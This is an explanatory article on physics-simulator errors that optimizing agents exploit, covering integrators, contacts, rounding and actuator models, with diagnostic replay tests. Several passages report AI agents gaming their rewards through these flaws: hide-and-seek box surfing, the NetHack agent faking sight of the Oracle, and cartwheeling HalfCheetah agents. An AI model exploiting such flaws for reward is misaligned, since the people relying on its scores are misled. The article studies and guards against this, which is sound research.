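# Kinds of physics-simulator error that optimizing agents exploit

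## What a physics simulator computes and how an optimizer comes to exploit it

A physics simulator computes how bodies move under forces in short time steps. Engineers and researchers use simulators to train robot controllers, design mechanisms and animate characters, because simulated trials cost little and damage no equipment. They often use the simulator with an optimizer, which is any procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour or designs, such as artificial evolution, reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from a numerical reward), trajectory optimization or planning. Every simulator differs from the real system in some way, and sometimes the optimizer's best result scores well only because of that difference. Such a result is called a simulator exploit.

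In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher who was evolving the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks, warned that the simulation had to be reasonably accurate. Any bug that leaked energy, and even round-off error, would "inevitably be discovered and exploited". He wrote that letting evolution find the bugs was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. He had seen such exploits himself, and the web page for his film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) points to a reel of outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

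Other people had the same experience, but for a long time they mostly told each other about it at conferences. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who run evolution on computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand anecdotes. In one group of these, evolution found and exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware. The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), covers machine learning in general and contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and ten from the public record.

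Stories of this kind can prove that an error occurs and that an optimizer can reach it, but they can't establish how often this happens. The organizers asked for surprises, so contributors had little reason to report runs in which the simulator was not exploited. On the other hand, many exploits presumably go unpublished because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers tend to fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. They suggest surveying practitioners, but a survey would measure how often people feel surprised, not the share of runs that end in an exploit. The sequel is not an independent check on the first collection, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organize both, and most of its cases lie outside simulated mechanics.

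### One update of the simulator

The state is the list of numbers that the simulator carries from one moment to the next. For a loose block, these are its position, orientation, velocity and rate of spin. The state of a jointed robot also includes its joint angles and their rates of change. The timestep, *h*, is the amount of simulated time each update covers. It is usually fixed, but some simulators, such as ArtiSynth, let it vary between models and during a run.

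The simulator begins each update by reading the state and the controller's current command. The controller generally issues commands less often than the simulator updates. If the timestep *h* is 2 milliseconds and the control interval (the time between new commands) is 20 milliseconds, each command stays in force for ten updates.

Next the simulator adds up the forces it can compute directly, such as those from gravity, springs, drag and motors. Then it finds contacts by testing which pairs of bodies touch or overlap.

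The contact solver then computes the forces that keep those bodies from passing through each other. A contact force can push but not pull, and it can act only where there is no gap. Friction can't exceed a certain multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together. A force at one contact also changes the motion at all the others, so the solver has to find all the forces together. This is usually formulated as a complementarity problem, in which either the gap or the force must be zero at each contact. Such problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all of them efficiently. MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics and reinforcement-learning research, replaces this with a convex optimization problem that permits soft contacts. Its designers deliberately changed the physics of contact in this way because the convex problem is far easier to solve.

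Once all the forces are in, the simulator has an acceleration for every body. The integrator is the rule that turns accelerations into the next state. The simplest such rule, forward Euler, pretends that velocity and acceleration stay constant for the whole timestep:

new position = old position + *h* × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + *h* × acceleration

Last, the computer rounds each number it stores to about seven significant digits in single precision or sixteen in double, and the next update starts from the rounded state.

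Real engines order these stages differently. MuJoCo roughly follows the order above, computing accelerations for the current instant and then integrating across the timestep. It also has an optional integrator that solves the constraints directly in discrete time. According to its *In Depth Simulation Description*, the game engine CryEngine moves the bodies first, then checks for collisions, and then its contact solver corrects only the velocities.

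A 1 kg ball is 1 cm above the floor and falling at 2 m/s, and the time step *h* is 0.01 s. Gravity is the only force on it. The contact search finds no contacts because the ball is still in the air, so the solver has nothing to resolve. Forward Euler then moves the ball down by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 m, to 1 cm below the floor, and increases its speed to about 2.1 m/s.

A real ball would have hit the floor about halfway through the interval, but the simulator doesn't compute the ball's position at that point. By the next update, the ball overlaps the floor. Real bodies can't overlap this way, but the solver still has to compute a force in response to this overlap, called a penetration. If that force sends the ball up faster than it came down, the simulation has created energy, even though no line of code is wrong.

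### The energy balance

"From nowhere" has an exact meaning:

change in mechanical energy = actuator work − dissipation

Mechanical energy is the energy of motion plus stored energy, such as that of height or of a stretched spring. Actuator work is the energy that motors or muscles add, and dissipation is the energy that friction, damping and inelastic impacts remove. If anything else does work on the system, such as a moving platform or wind, that work must be counted separately. The energy residual is the change in mechanical energy that none of these terms explains, and it is close to zero in a faithful simulation.

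Forward Euler fails this test even for a body in free fall, with no contact and no bug. Over one update the potential energy changes by *mghv*, where *v* is the upward velocity, and the kinetic energy changes by −*mghv* + ½*mg*²*h*². The *mghv* terms cancel, leaving a gain of ½*mg*²*h*² on every update, whether the body is rising or falling. For the 1 kg ball at *h* = 0.01 s, the gain is about 0.005 joules per update. After the ball has fallen from rest for one second, the error totals about half a joule, compared with a true kinetic energy of 48 joules.

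A person watching the animation would never notice a gain of one per cent. But the gain always has the same sign, and a hopping creature receives it the whole time it is off the ground.

The balance does not catch everything. A body that slips through a wall at constant speed has broken no energy account.

### The layers at which error enters

A physics simulator turns the real world into a number on the screen in four steps, and each step can introduce its own kind of error.

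The first step turns the real system into equations. Somebody leaves out the flow of the water or treats a bending strut as rigid, usually by choice. The result is a modelling approximation, meaning that the specification itself differs from the real system. Dharna and colleagues describe one from a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI researchers built in MuJoCo. The agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the rules allowed this even when they were off the ground, so agents who climbed onto a box could "surf" it over the other team's walls.

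The second translation turns equations that hold at every instant into a numerical scheme that computes the state at only some instants. This step introduced the error in the falling-ball example and the one that Sims's early swimmers exploited, gaining speed from a crude integrator.

An implementation bug occurs when the code does not compute what the scheme specifies. The creatures that Sims evolved for jumping exploited a bug in the collision routine. In the video game NERO, whose robots evolve while people play, the robots evolved to walk up vertical walls with a peculiar wiggle. Lehman and colleagues trace this behavior to a little-known bug in the commercial engine the game was built on. NERO's developers had not written the bug and had no particular reason to look for it.

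Finally, the simulator runs on a computer that can store numbers only with limited range and precision. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier deck, and the simulator showed near-perfect braking almost at once. This happened because the forces had grown too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero.

Distinguishing the layers matters because fixing errors in one does not fix errors in another. Halving the timestep reduces the numerical scheme's error, but if the model omits friction, the result is a more accurate solution to equations that still lack friction.

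### Why search finds what ordinary use misses

People check a simulator on the motions they have in mind. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's first integrator worked well for typical motion but went wrong when small body parts twitched quickly. No animator would have thought to test that motion, but an optimizer that starts from random bodies and random controllers tries it along with many others.

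Optimizers find exploitable errors partly because a simulator lets them run so many trials. Sims tested several hundred creatures in each generation, so a hundred generations would mean tens of thousands of trials. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which interactions have no real consequences. An algorithm can therefore run parallel copies, reset to any state, and draw several outcomes from the same state and action. One algorithm discussed in the paper uses up to 1,024 copies at once. A physical robot would break long before it perfected a strange movement such as landing on its own elbow.

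Selection matters more than volume, though. A candidate's simulated score is its true score plus an error. Even if the errors average zero across all candidates, they tend to favour the winners, because a candidate is more likely to win when its error is in its favour. If 10,000 candidates are equally good in reality and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the top scorer's error will average nearly four standard deviations in its favour. Errors that hurt candidates also do damage, because good designs drop out of the population unnoticed.

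Simulator errors cluster in unusual states, where they may be very large, and search can move towards them gradually. If a slight twitch makes a simulated creature slightly faster, that creature leaves more offspring, and some of them will twitch faster. The error also recurs on every update, so a gain of 0.005 joules can accumulate until it moves the creature. The procedure cannot distinguish a fast swimmer from one that only appears fast because of a calculation error.

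Sims's "inevitably" is probably too strong if taken literally. An optimizer will settle on an error only if it can reach the error from its starting point and if exploiting it earns more reward than the intended behaviour. Some errors earn no reward, and a weak search may miss those that would. A simulator with no known exploits may therefore have been run only with optimizers that couldn't find them. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the dungeon game NetHack whose task was to find a character called the Oracle. The agent ate a hallucinogenic monster on the first level and waited until a nearby creature *looked* like the Oracle, which was enough for the reward. Earlier algorithms in the same environment had never found this strategy, and the researchers guess that their method did because it explored better. NetHack has almost no physics, but the same reasoning applies to physics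 simulators. A simulator that a weaker optimizer didn't exploit needs to be checked again when a stronger one is used.

### Exploits and badly chosen rewards

Some absurd results come from a badly chosen score rather than a simulator error. When Sims first scored creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. A real tower would also have fallen and earned the same score, so Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. If a behaviour would still score well in the real system, the reward needs changing; otherwise, the simulator does. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between these cases fuzzy. In the hide-and-seek game, for example, hiders at first won by running away forever across an endless plain, and the researchers changed both the environment, by adding walls,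 and the reward, by penalizing distance. In another case, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon and got all the atoms stacked on a single point. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function because the energy model was the score, but the same model also supplied the physics, which was wrong.

### The classes of error

The known physics exploits fall into five classes, based on the simulator error behind them. The first is time-stepping error, which includes errors from the choice of timestep and the choice of integrator. The second is error in contact handling, where bodies overlap or pass through one another. The third is error in computer arithmetic, such as rounding and overflow. The fourth is actuators that deliver energy the model never accounts for. The fifth is simplified fluids and materials, such as water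 that does not flow, air that pushes in the wrong direction, and soft bodies that behave as no real material could.

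## Finding which error an exploit depends on

A suspiciously high score can come from any of several simulator errors that look the same on screen. A creature that shoots across the floor, for example, may be exploiting a long timestep, a bad contact force, a rounding error or a motor with no power limit. An engineer can replay the same motion with one thing changed at a time and see which change removes the high score. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks: halving the timestep, then raising the precision, then switching to another contact solver or engine, then checking the energy balance, and finally comparing against the real hardware or measurements taken from it.

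### Preparing the replay

The engineer first saves the starting state, every command and when it took effect, the random seeds and the exact simulator version, then replays the run with nothing changed. If the score differs, the replay tool is altering the result and the later tests can't be trusted. Timing mistakes are easy to make. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that published evaluation code for a simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, fed in each joint command one step late. This raised the one-step prediction error by 55 per cent.

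A replay can use the recorded commands or let the controller run again and choose new ones. Only the second lets the controller read the robot's state and correct its balance. Singh built a model of ANYmal D in MuJoCo and played recorded commands into it. After 100 control steps, or two seconds, the model's prediction was worse than a forecast that held the robot's last state constant. But when the robot's published walking controller ran in the same model, the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. An engineer who tested only the recorded commands might have mistaken a working walk for an exploit.

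It also helps to run a trusted motion, such as an ordinary walk, through every test alongside the suspect one. If halving the timestep ruins both, the test has revealed a problem with the setup or the simulator as a whole, but nothing specific to the suspect motion.

### The five tests

A test at **half the timestep** must keep the timing of the commands, so a command that lasted ten updates now lasts twenty. Otherwise the test changes the controller as well as the physics. The 1 kg ball that gained about half a joule from forward Euler in a one-second fall gains only 0.24 joules at half the timestep, because each update adds a quarter as much energy and there are twice as many updates. At a quarter of the timestep it gains 0.12 joules. The second halving is worth the computer time because a steady decrease is much better evidence than a single difference. With each halving, the error halves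 for a first-order integrator such as Euler and falls to a quarter for a second-order one. If the score changes erratically instead, the more likely cause is contact, with the simulator detecting a collision at one timestep and missing it at another.

**Higher precision.** The engineer rebuilds the simulator to store numbers in double instead of single precision and keeps the timestep the same. If the score drops sharply, the trajectory probably relied on rounding or overflow. An unchanged score is weaker evidence against this if part of the engine, such as the collision code, still uses single precision.

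**Another contact solver or engine.** If an engine offers several contact solvers, switching between them changes less than moving to another engine, which also has different defaults for friction and damping. Moving a robot to another engine properly takes real work. The recordings in Singh's audit came from the simulator Isaac Lab. To reproduce the robot in MuJoCo, Singh fitted a motor model with a 20-millisecond delay to the recorded torques, then chose friction and three other constants from a grid of 108 combinations. Singh also decided in advance to count results from the new model only if the published controller could walk in it.

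An exploit that works in two engines may still depend on a simulator error, because the engines may share the approximation it relies on. For example, both may treat every body as perfectly rigid, or let a motor deliver whatever force the controller commands.

An energy account computes the energy residual at every update without changing the simulation. A drift that keeps the same sign while the body is in the air suggests an error in the integrator, and a spike at the moment of contact suggests one in the contact solver. If the residual stays near zero while the motors do an implausibly large amount of work, that suggests an error in the actuator model. Because the account uses the simulator's own forces, it can miss errors in how those forces are calculated. For example, if a wrong drag law pushes a swimmer forward, the account counts the push as work done by the water, and the residual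 stays near zero.

**Hardware or measurements.** The methods above compare simulations with each other, so they can miss an approximation that all the simulators share. Measuring the real system can reveal it. But a failed run on a real robot doesn't identify the cause, since the motors, sensors and floor all differ from the model at once. Measuring one part by itself, such as the drag on a single fin, often gives a clearer answer than running the whole behaviour and is less likely to break the robot.

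| Test | Where a collapsed score or large residual points | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Half the timestep | Time stepping, or contacts that depend on the timestep | Chaotic motion diverges anyway; the control interval may have changed by accident |
| Higher precision | Rounding or overflow | Chaotic motion diverges anyway; parts of the engine may still use single precision |
| Another contact solver or engine | Contact handling, or a bug in the first engine | Friction, damping or motor settings may differ; both engines may share an approximation |
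| Energy account | The integrator, the contact solver or the actuators, depending on when the energy appears | Passing through a wall can leave energy unchanged; a wrong force law can still balance |
| Hardware or measurements | The model itself, including fluids, materials and actuators | Many things differ at once; the measurements may not cover the exploited motion |

### When a result has really changed

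In chaotic motion, small differences grow exponentially, and a creature tumbling over its own limbs can easily be chaotic. Suppose differences grow by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, every second. A rounding difference of 10⁻⁷ metres, typical of single precision, reaches 10 centimetres after about 1.4 seconds. A double-precision difference of 10⁻¹⁶ metres takes about 3.5 seconds. So the two replays will soon follow different paths even if the high score doesn't depend on precision.

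The engineer should therefore compare many scores from each simulator. The engineer runs the original simulator from perhaps a hundred starting states, each changed by a tiny random amount, and records the spread of scores, then runs the changed simulator from the same states. If a creature covers 8 to 11 metres at the original timestep but only 1 to 2 metres at half of it, the exploit depends on the timestep. It doesn't if both sets of scores lie between 8 and 11 metres, however different the paths look.

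Some behaviours that don't exploit an error also fail when the simulator changes. An optimizer may have tuned a backflip so finely to one simulator that any change spoils the landing. A short period of further optimization in the changed simulator helps distinguish these behaviours from exploits. If the same backflip soon scores well again, it needed only retuning, but if the optimizer has to abandon the movement, the backflip probably depended on the original error.

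### Bugs, approximations and two kinds of checking

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that they are the right equations for the system. Halving the timestep and raising the precision are forms of verification. Only comparison with the real system can validate a model. Trying another engine falls somewhere between the two, since it may solve the same equations by a different method or solve slightly different equations.

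An implementation bug is a failure of verification, while a modelling approximation can pass verification and still fail validation. A bug needs a patch, and almost nobody will miss the old behaviour. But an approximation is usually made for a reason such as speed, and other users may depend on it, so the person running the search has to choose a different model or keep the optimizer away from the states where the approximation fails.

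Asking whether a careful reader of the specification could have predicted the exploit helps to decide which one is present. Soft contact is an awkward case. If contact behaves like a critically damped spring (one that settles without bouncing) with a time constant *τ*, a body resting on the floor sinks by *gτ²*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At *τ* = 0.01 s, the contact time constant that Singh chose for ANYmal D, the body sinks about 1 millimetre, which hardly matters for walking. But penetration grows with force. If a different task lets an agent press a light box against a wall with 50 times the box's weight, the box sinks in about 5 centimetres. That is past the middle of a wall 8 centimetres thick, so a solver that pushes bodies out by the shortest route will push the box out of the far side.

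The behavior in that example is consistent with the documentation, and by the definitions above it is an approximation. But it has the same effect as a bug in the box task, and the user still has to fix it by stiffening the contact, thickening the wall or limiting the force.

### Hide-and-seek: one experiment, two causes

The hide-and-seek game shows why a single experiment may need more than one diagnosis. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a MuJoCo world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite reward. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each episode, which gave the hiders time to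 prepare.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts from boxes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, so the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort.

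This is the box surfing mentioned earlier. It worked because an agent holding the box beneath it carried the box along whenever it pushed itself. On the floor, the agents' "move" force reasonably approximates legs or wheels pushing against the ground. On top of a box, a real agent would push the box backwards with the same force that drove it forwards, and if it was also holding the box, neither would move.

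Ramp removal had a different cause. Dharna and colleagues quote the team's explanation that the hiders abused MuJoCo's contact physics, and add that the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle until it went through the wall. The technology site Packt Hub lists another ramp trick from the same project, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward.

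The replay tests should separate these causes. Surfing should still work with a smaller timestep and higher precision, because the simulator would apply the same force. It should also work in another engine if somebody copied the "move" action over. An energy check would miss it, because the push would count as actuator work, but a momentum check would show a force without a reaction. Ramp removal should instead depend on the timestep, the contact settings and the solver. The two exploits also need different repairs. Allowing the "move" force only on the ground would end surfing but leave the ramps as easy to remove as before, and stiffer contact would not stop surfing.

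Surfing doesn't seem to be a bug in the physics simulator under the definitions used here, though Dharna and colleagues call it one. The engine applied the force it was given, and the fault lay in the action model the researchers had built on top of it. "Bug" may fit ramp removal better, but if the ramp sank through the wall because of MuJoCo's documented soft contacts, that was also an approximation.

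It is also debatable whether surfing was an exploit. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth of six strategies that emerged from the game, and elsewhere list it among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited. Surfing is a legal move if the game isn't meant to model anything else, but it is an exploit if the simulated agents stand for real bodies. Replay tests cannot determine what a simulator is supposed to represent.

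### Surprises that obey the physics

A strange motion can be physically valid, and the procedure must be able to recognize when it is. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6, which had to reach a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They looked at the behaviour and found that a bug had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and inertia turned the whole robot slightly. It repeated this until it reached the target.

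There was a real bug, but the arm succeeded in spite of it. A person on a swivel chair can turn in much the same way, by swinging their arms slowly in one direction and quickly in the other. This requires friction at the base. Without friction, the total angular momentum would stay at zero, and swinging the elbow out and back would leave the arm facing the way it started, however fast it moved. An engineer checking the result should therefore examine the friction model most closely. If the movement survives the numerical tests and a realistic range of friction values, the engineer shouldn't reject it just because nobody intended it.

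A more recent case may not depend on a simulator error at all. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed a rule that ended each trial when a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to propel itself with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, its feet rarely touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this as a case of an agent exploiting a physics-engine bug. But nothing in their description breaks a physical law, and people can also scoot along a floor. Without a replay or a check on the motor strength and friction, the evidence shows only an unexpected gait.

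### Learned simulators

The replay tests assume that the simulator contains equations and a method of solving them, but a learned simulator has neither. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next state from recent states and commands, and it runs forward by using its own predictions as input. Optimizers exploit learned simulators too. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a learned version of the video game *Doom*. According to Dharna and colleagues, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements could make it disappear.

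Singh's audit of the Robotic World Model, a published neural-network simulator of ANYmal D, is an example of diagnosis in this setting. Singh rebuilt the simulator from the papers and released code. The rebuilt network reproduced the released module's outputs bit for bit, and its training losses and gradients matched exactly. This was about as thorough as verification gets, though it tested only whether the rebuild matched a reference program. Singh then trained rebuilt networks on the data the original team had released, and trained walking controllers inside three of them.

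The simulators predicted a fall in at most one of 512 imagined episodes, but the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model. A controller trained in the originally released network fell in only 10 per cent of its MuJoCo episodes, although its imagined score was lower, at 2.07 compared with between 3.79 and 5.13 for the others.

Singh traced this mainly to the training data, and no line of code or equation accounts for it. The data covered 200 seconds of walking in which the robot never fell, so the part of the network that should predict falls had no examples to learn from. The failed controllers' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the published controller. When Singh gave the simulators the true history leading up to a real fall, they predicted the fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases.

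Most of the replay tests have no good equivalent here. A network that has learned to predict 20 milliseconds ahead can't simply be run at half the timestep. Changing the precision is possible, but it damages the model instead of isolating an error. Rounding the released network's weights to 8 bits tripled its prediction error at 100 steps. Singh also tried checking whether the predicted joint angles were consistent with the predicted joint speeds. This check ranked whole simulators well by their accuracy on recorded commands, but as an alarm during a run it did no better than chance, because a wrong prediction can still be consistent with itself.

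More data did not produce a working simulator either. Singh trained new networks on 6 million transitions from the MuJoCo model, including noisy and random motion. One of them predicted MuJoCo's physics more accurately than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the published controller inside it, the controller fell in 39 per cent of imagined episodes, compared with none in the released network. Singh attributes this partly to design mistakes, including too little training, but does not claim to know the full reason.

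Running a trusted controller inside the simulator was the most useful check in the audit. It was far better than 8-step prediction error at ranking 19 versions of the released network by how well controllers newly trained in them would walk. But all 19 came from the same original, so the check may only have measured how far each had drifted from it. "Physics" in these results means a MuJoCo model that Singh built by hand. The published controller walks in that model, which is some reassurance, but nobody has yet repeated the tests on a real ANYmal D.

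## Choosing the timestep and the control rate

An engineer has to choose a timestep and a control interval before any search begins. Both affect how much energy an optimizer can gain from simulator error, and for the simplest integrator a few lines of algebra give the exact amount.

### How forward Euler creates energy

Consider a 1 kg mass on a frictionless spring, swinging back and forth with angular frequency *w*. At *w* = 10 radians per second it makes about 1.6 swings a second. At position *x* and velocity *v*, its acceleration is −*w*²*x* and its energy is *E* = ½*v*² + ½*w*²*x*². One update of forward Euler (also called explicit Euler) gives:

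new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *hw*²*x*

Putting these into the formula for energy gives:

new *E* = ½(*v* − *hw*²*x*)² + ½*w*²(*x* + *hv*)²

When we multiply out the brackets, the terms −*hw*²*xv* and +*hw*²*xv* cancel, and the rest simplifies to:

new *E* = (1 + *h*²*w*²) × *E*

A real frictionless spring keeps *E* constant. In the simulation, every update multiplies *E* by 1 + *h*²*w*², whatever the mass's position or velocity. The gain therefore compounds, whereas the falling ball gained a fixed amount of energy per update.

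With *h* = 0.01 s, the energy of a spring with *w* = 1 rad/s grows by about 10 per cent in ten seconds, which few people would notice. At *w* = 10 rad/s, it grows by 1 per cent per update, or about 21,000-fold in the same ten seconds. At *w* = 50 rad/s, it grows by 25 per cent per update, or 9.3-fold in ten updates, which take a tenth of a second.

Over a second, the energy grows by a factor of roughly *e* to the power *hw*², where *h* is the timestep and *w* is the frequency, so frequency matters more than the timestep. A part with mass *m* on a joint with stiffness *k* swings at *w* = √(*k*/*m*). Making the part a hundred times lighter makes it swing ten times faster and the exponent a hundred times larger. An optimizer that can change the size of body parts will therefore gain the most spurious energy from small parts that move fast.

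### Sims's swimmers

According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the creatures that Sims evolved to swim drew "free energy" from his simple Euler integrator by twitching small body parts quickly, which pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Sims's later simulator suggests how this could have worked. The water resisted each moving surface in proportion to its area and speed, so a flipper with extra energy pushed harder on the water and could push the body harder. Sims also based each joint's strength on the larger cross-section of the two parts it connected. A tiny flipper on a large body could therefore have a very strong muscle.

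Drag can also create energy under Euler integration. If drag decelerates a part by *c* times its velocity, each update multiplies the velocity by 1 − *hc*. Once *hc* exceeds 2, this factor is below −1, so the part reverses direction at every update and moves faster each time. Thin, light parts have the largest *c*. Nobody seems to have recorded whether the swimmers gained their energy from drag, springy joints or both.

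After Sims patched the exploit, the creatures evolved ways of swimming that broke no physical laws. He presumably changed the integrator, because the simulator he described in 1994 used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method. This method estimates its error at each step and takes shorter steps when the error is large, so a creature that twitched faster would have triggered a smaller timestep.

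### Accuracy, stability and stiffness

An integrator has order *p* if its error over a fixed time span shrinks in proportion to *h*ᵖ. Forward Euler has order 1. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, RK4, calculates the forces four times per update and combines the results. With *h* = 0.01 s and *w* = 10, RK4 loses about 14 millionths of the spring's energy in ten seconds. With the same amount of computation, forward Euler could take steps a quarter as long, but the energy would still grow 12-fold.

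A high-order integrator helps only if the timestep is small enough to keep it stable. RK4 becomes unstable on the same spring when *hw* exceeds about 2.8, and the motion grows without bound. MuJoCo's *Computation* gives a limit of roughly *h* = 2/*w* for methods that don't treat stiffness implicitly, where *w* is the highest natural frequency in the model. Forward Euler has no stable timestep for an undamped spring.

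This takes a lot of computation in a stiff system, where some parts can move much faster than the motion of interest. Suppose a walking robot has a 1-gram toe on a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre. The toe's natural frequency is 1,000 rad/s, so the timestep limit is 2 milliseconds, even if the robot takes only one step a second.

Controllers can make a system stiff too. A motor that drives a joint towards a target angle acts like a spring, and raising its gain stiffens the spring. The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another physics engine, lists high-gain controllers alongside stiff springs and damping as causes of instability at large timesteps. If the optimizer can choose the gains, it can push the simulation past its stability limit. Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Dexterity*, let some of their humanoid's controllers adjust the stiffness of each joint, but only by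 multiplying the normal gains by a number between 0 and 1. They did this so that the robot could feel for objects more gently, but it also prevents the controller from making the joints stiffer than the engineer planned for.

### Implicit methods and artificial damping

An implicit method uses the forces at the end of the timestep instead of the beginning. Those forces depend on the state the simulator is trying to compute, so it has to solve an equation to find them, which takes more computation per update. But implicit Euler remains stable on the spring at any timestep.

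But implicit Euler removes energy that the spring should keep. Each update divides the energy by 1 + *h*²*w*², so the spring whose energy grew 21,000-fold under forward Euler ends with 1/21,000 of its initial energy. A spring with *w* = 50 loses a fifth of its energy at every update.

An optimizer can exploit this artificial damping if the task rewards stillness or precision. A robot arm with badly tuned, springy joints might stop at its target without shaking in the simulator, but shake on the real hardware. This exploit is harder to spot than a creature shooting across the floor, because the simulated motion looks like good control.

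Both errors appear in one of MuJoCo's example models, a complicated pendulum. It diverges quickly under the engine's default Euler method and its recommended "implicitfast" method, loses energy under the fuller implicit method, and conserves energy well under RK4. When damping or drag is large, however, an implicit method can be much more stable than RK4. MuJoCo's optional discrete-time integrator, added in September 2026, also treats springs and position-controlled motors implicitly. It remains stable at timesteps far beyond the usual limit, but it adds damping in contacts that grows with the timestep, so a stable simulation may still be inaccurate. Symplectic integrators, the subject of the next section, avoid steadily gaining or losing energy on problems like the spring.

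### What a convergence study establishes

In a convergence study, the engineer halves the timestep repeatedly, as in the replay test, and estimates the limit that the results approach. Suppose a creature travels 10 metres, then 9, then 8.5. The change has halved from 1 metre to 0.5, as it should for a first-order method. If the pattern continues, the distance will settle at about 8 metres, so the original result was about 2 metres too high.

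A good result shows only that the timestep is small enough for the motion tested. At *h* = 0.01 s, a test on the 1 rad/s spring would show an error of about 1 per cent per second, which the engineer might accept. The same timestep at 50 rad/s gives a 9.3-fold error in a tenth of a second. An optimizer will search for fast motions like this, so a study of an ordinary walk doesn't cover them.

The engineer therefore has to repeat the study on the best candidates as the search produces them. It's also worth testing the most violent motion the controller can command, such as every motor reversing at every decision.

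In *dm_control*, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) took a related approach to building benchmark tasks in MuJoCo. They blame most instability on the division of time into steps, and they call Sims's warning about exploits "Sims' Law". They ran several kinds of learning agent on each task and revised its design until they judged the physics stable and non-exploitable. This tests the simulator on motions that optimizers find, but only those found by the agents they ran.

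### Tuned agents that broke MuJoCo

A stronger search did push a MuJoCo task into numerical failure. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used automated methods to tune the hyperparameters of PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict how a simulated body moves and plans its actions with those predictions. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate and how far ahead to plan. The HalfCheetah task rewards a two-legged body in a two-dimensional world for running fast to the right.

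Some tuned agents learned to cartwheel instead of run. The best reached returns of around 50,000, about ten times the result with settings human experts chose. In some runs the cheetah went so fast that MuJoCo stopped with an overflow error. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a warning that the simulation had become unstable after about 40 simulated seconds.

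An episode lasted 1,000 control steps, so a return of 50,000 means an average reward of 50 per step. If the reward is roughly the speed in metres per second, the cheetah averaged about 180 kilometres an hour. With a timestep of 0.01 s, it would move half a metre between updates.

Changing the tuning method, without changing the physics, was enough to hide the cartwheel exploit. When one of the methods was used to tune the planner, no agent learned the cartwheel, and most scored around 10,000 with a running gait. This method returned agents to an earlier checkpoint when their performance dropped, so it kept replacing the ones that stumbled. Zhang and colleagues think agents had to stumble before they could learn to roll.

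Zhang and colleagues call the failure a bug, but they don't trace it to the timestep, the contacts or the motors. The simulation was invalid by the time it overflowed, but we can't tell from the overflow when the error began or whether it produced the cheetah's speed. A cartwheel is physically possible, so the motors may just have been too strong. Replaying the cartwheel at half the timestep while tracking the energy would help to distinguish a simulation error from overly strong motors.

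The reward also mattered, because it kept rising with speed. In the similar Cheetah task designed by Tassa and colleagues, the reward stops increasing at 10 metres per second. This removes the incentive to go faster, though it doesn't fix the physics.

### Exploits that depend on the control rate

The control interval limits how quickly an agent can reverse its motors. If it reverses them at every decision, the command repeats every two intervals, so *hw* = π/*n*, where *n* is the number of timesteps per interval. With one timestep per decision, *hw* is 3.14, which is above the stability limit of 2. It falls to 0.79 with four timesteps, and to 0.13 with the 25 used in an example from Tassa and colleagues. More timesteps per decision therefore keep the agent's commands further below the limit, though contacts and sudden changes of force can still excite faster motion. On a real robot, rapid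 reversals also heat and wear the motors, which many simulators don't model.

Motors that hold their force constant between decisions can also add energy. Suppose a controller imitates the frictionless spring by measuring the position, commanding the correct spring force and holding that force for a control interval *T*. The mass keeps moving during the interval, so the force no longer matches its position. Even if the simulator solves the motion exactly, the energy grows by an average factor of 1 + ½*w*²*T*² per decision. With *w* = 10 and *T* = 0.02 s, that is 2 per cent per decision, or about 20,000-fold in ten seconds.

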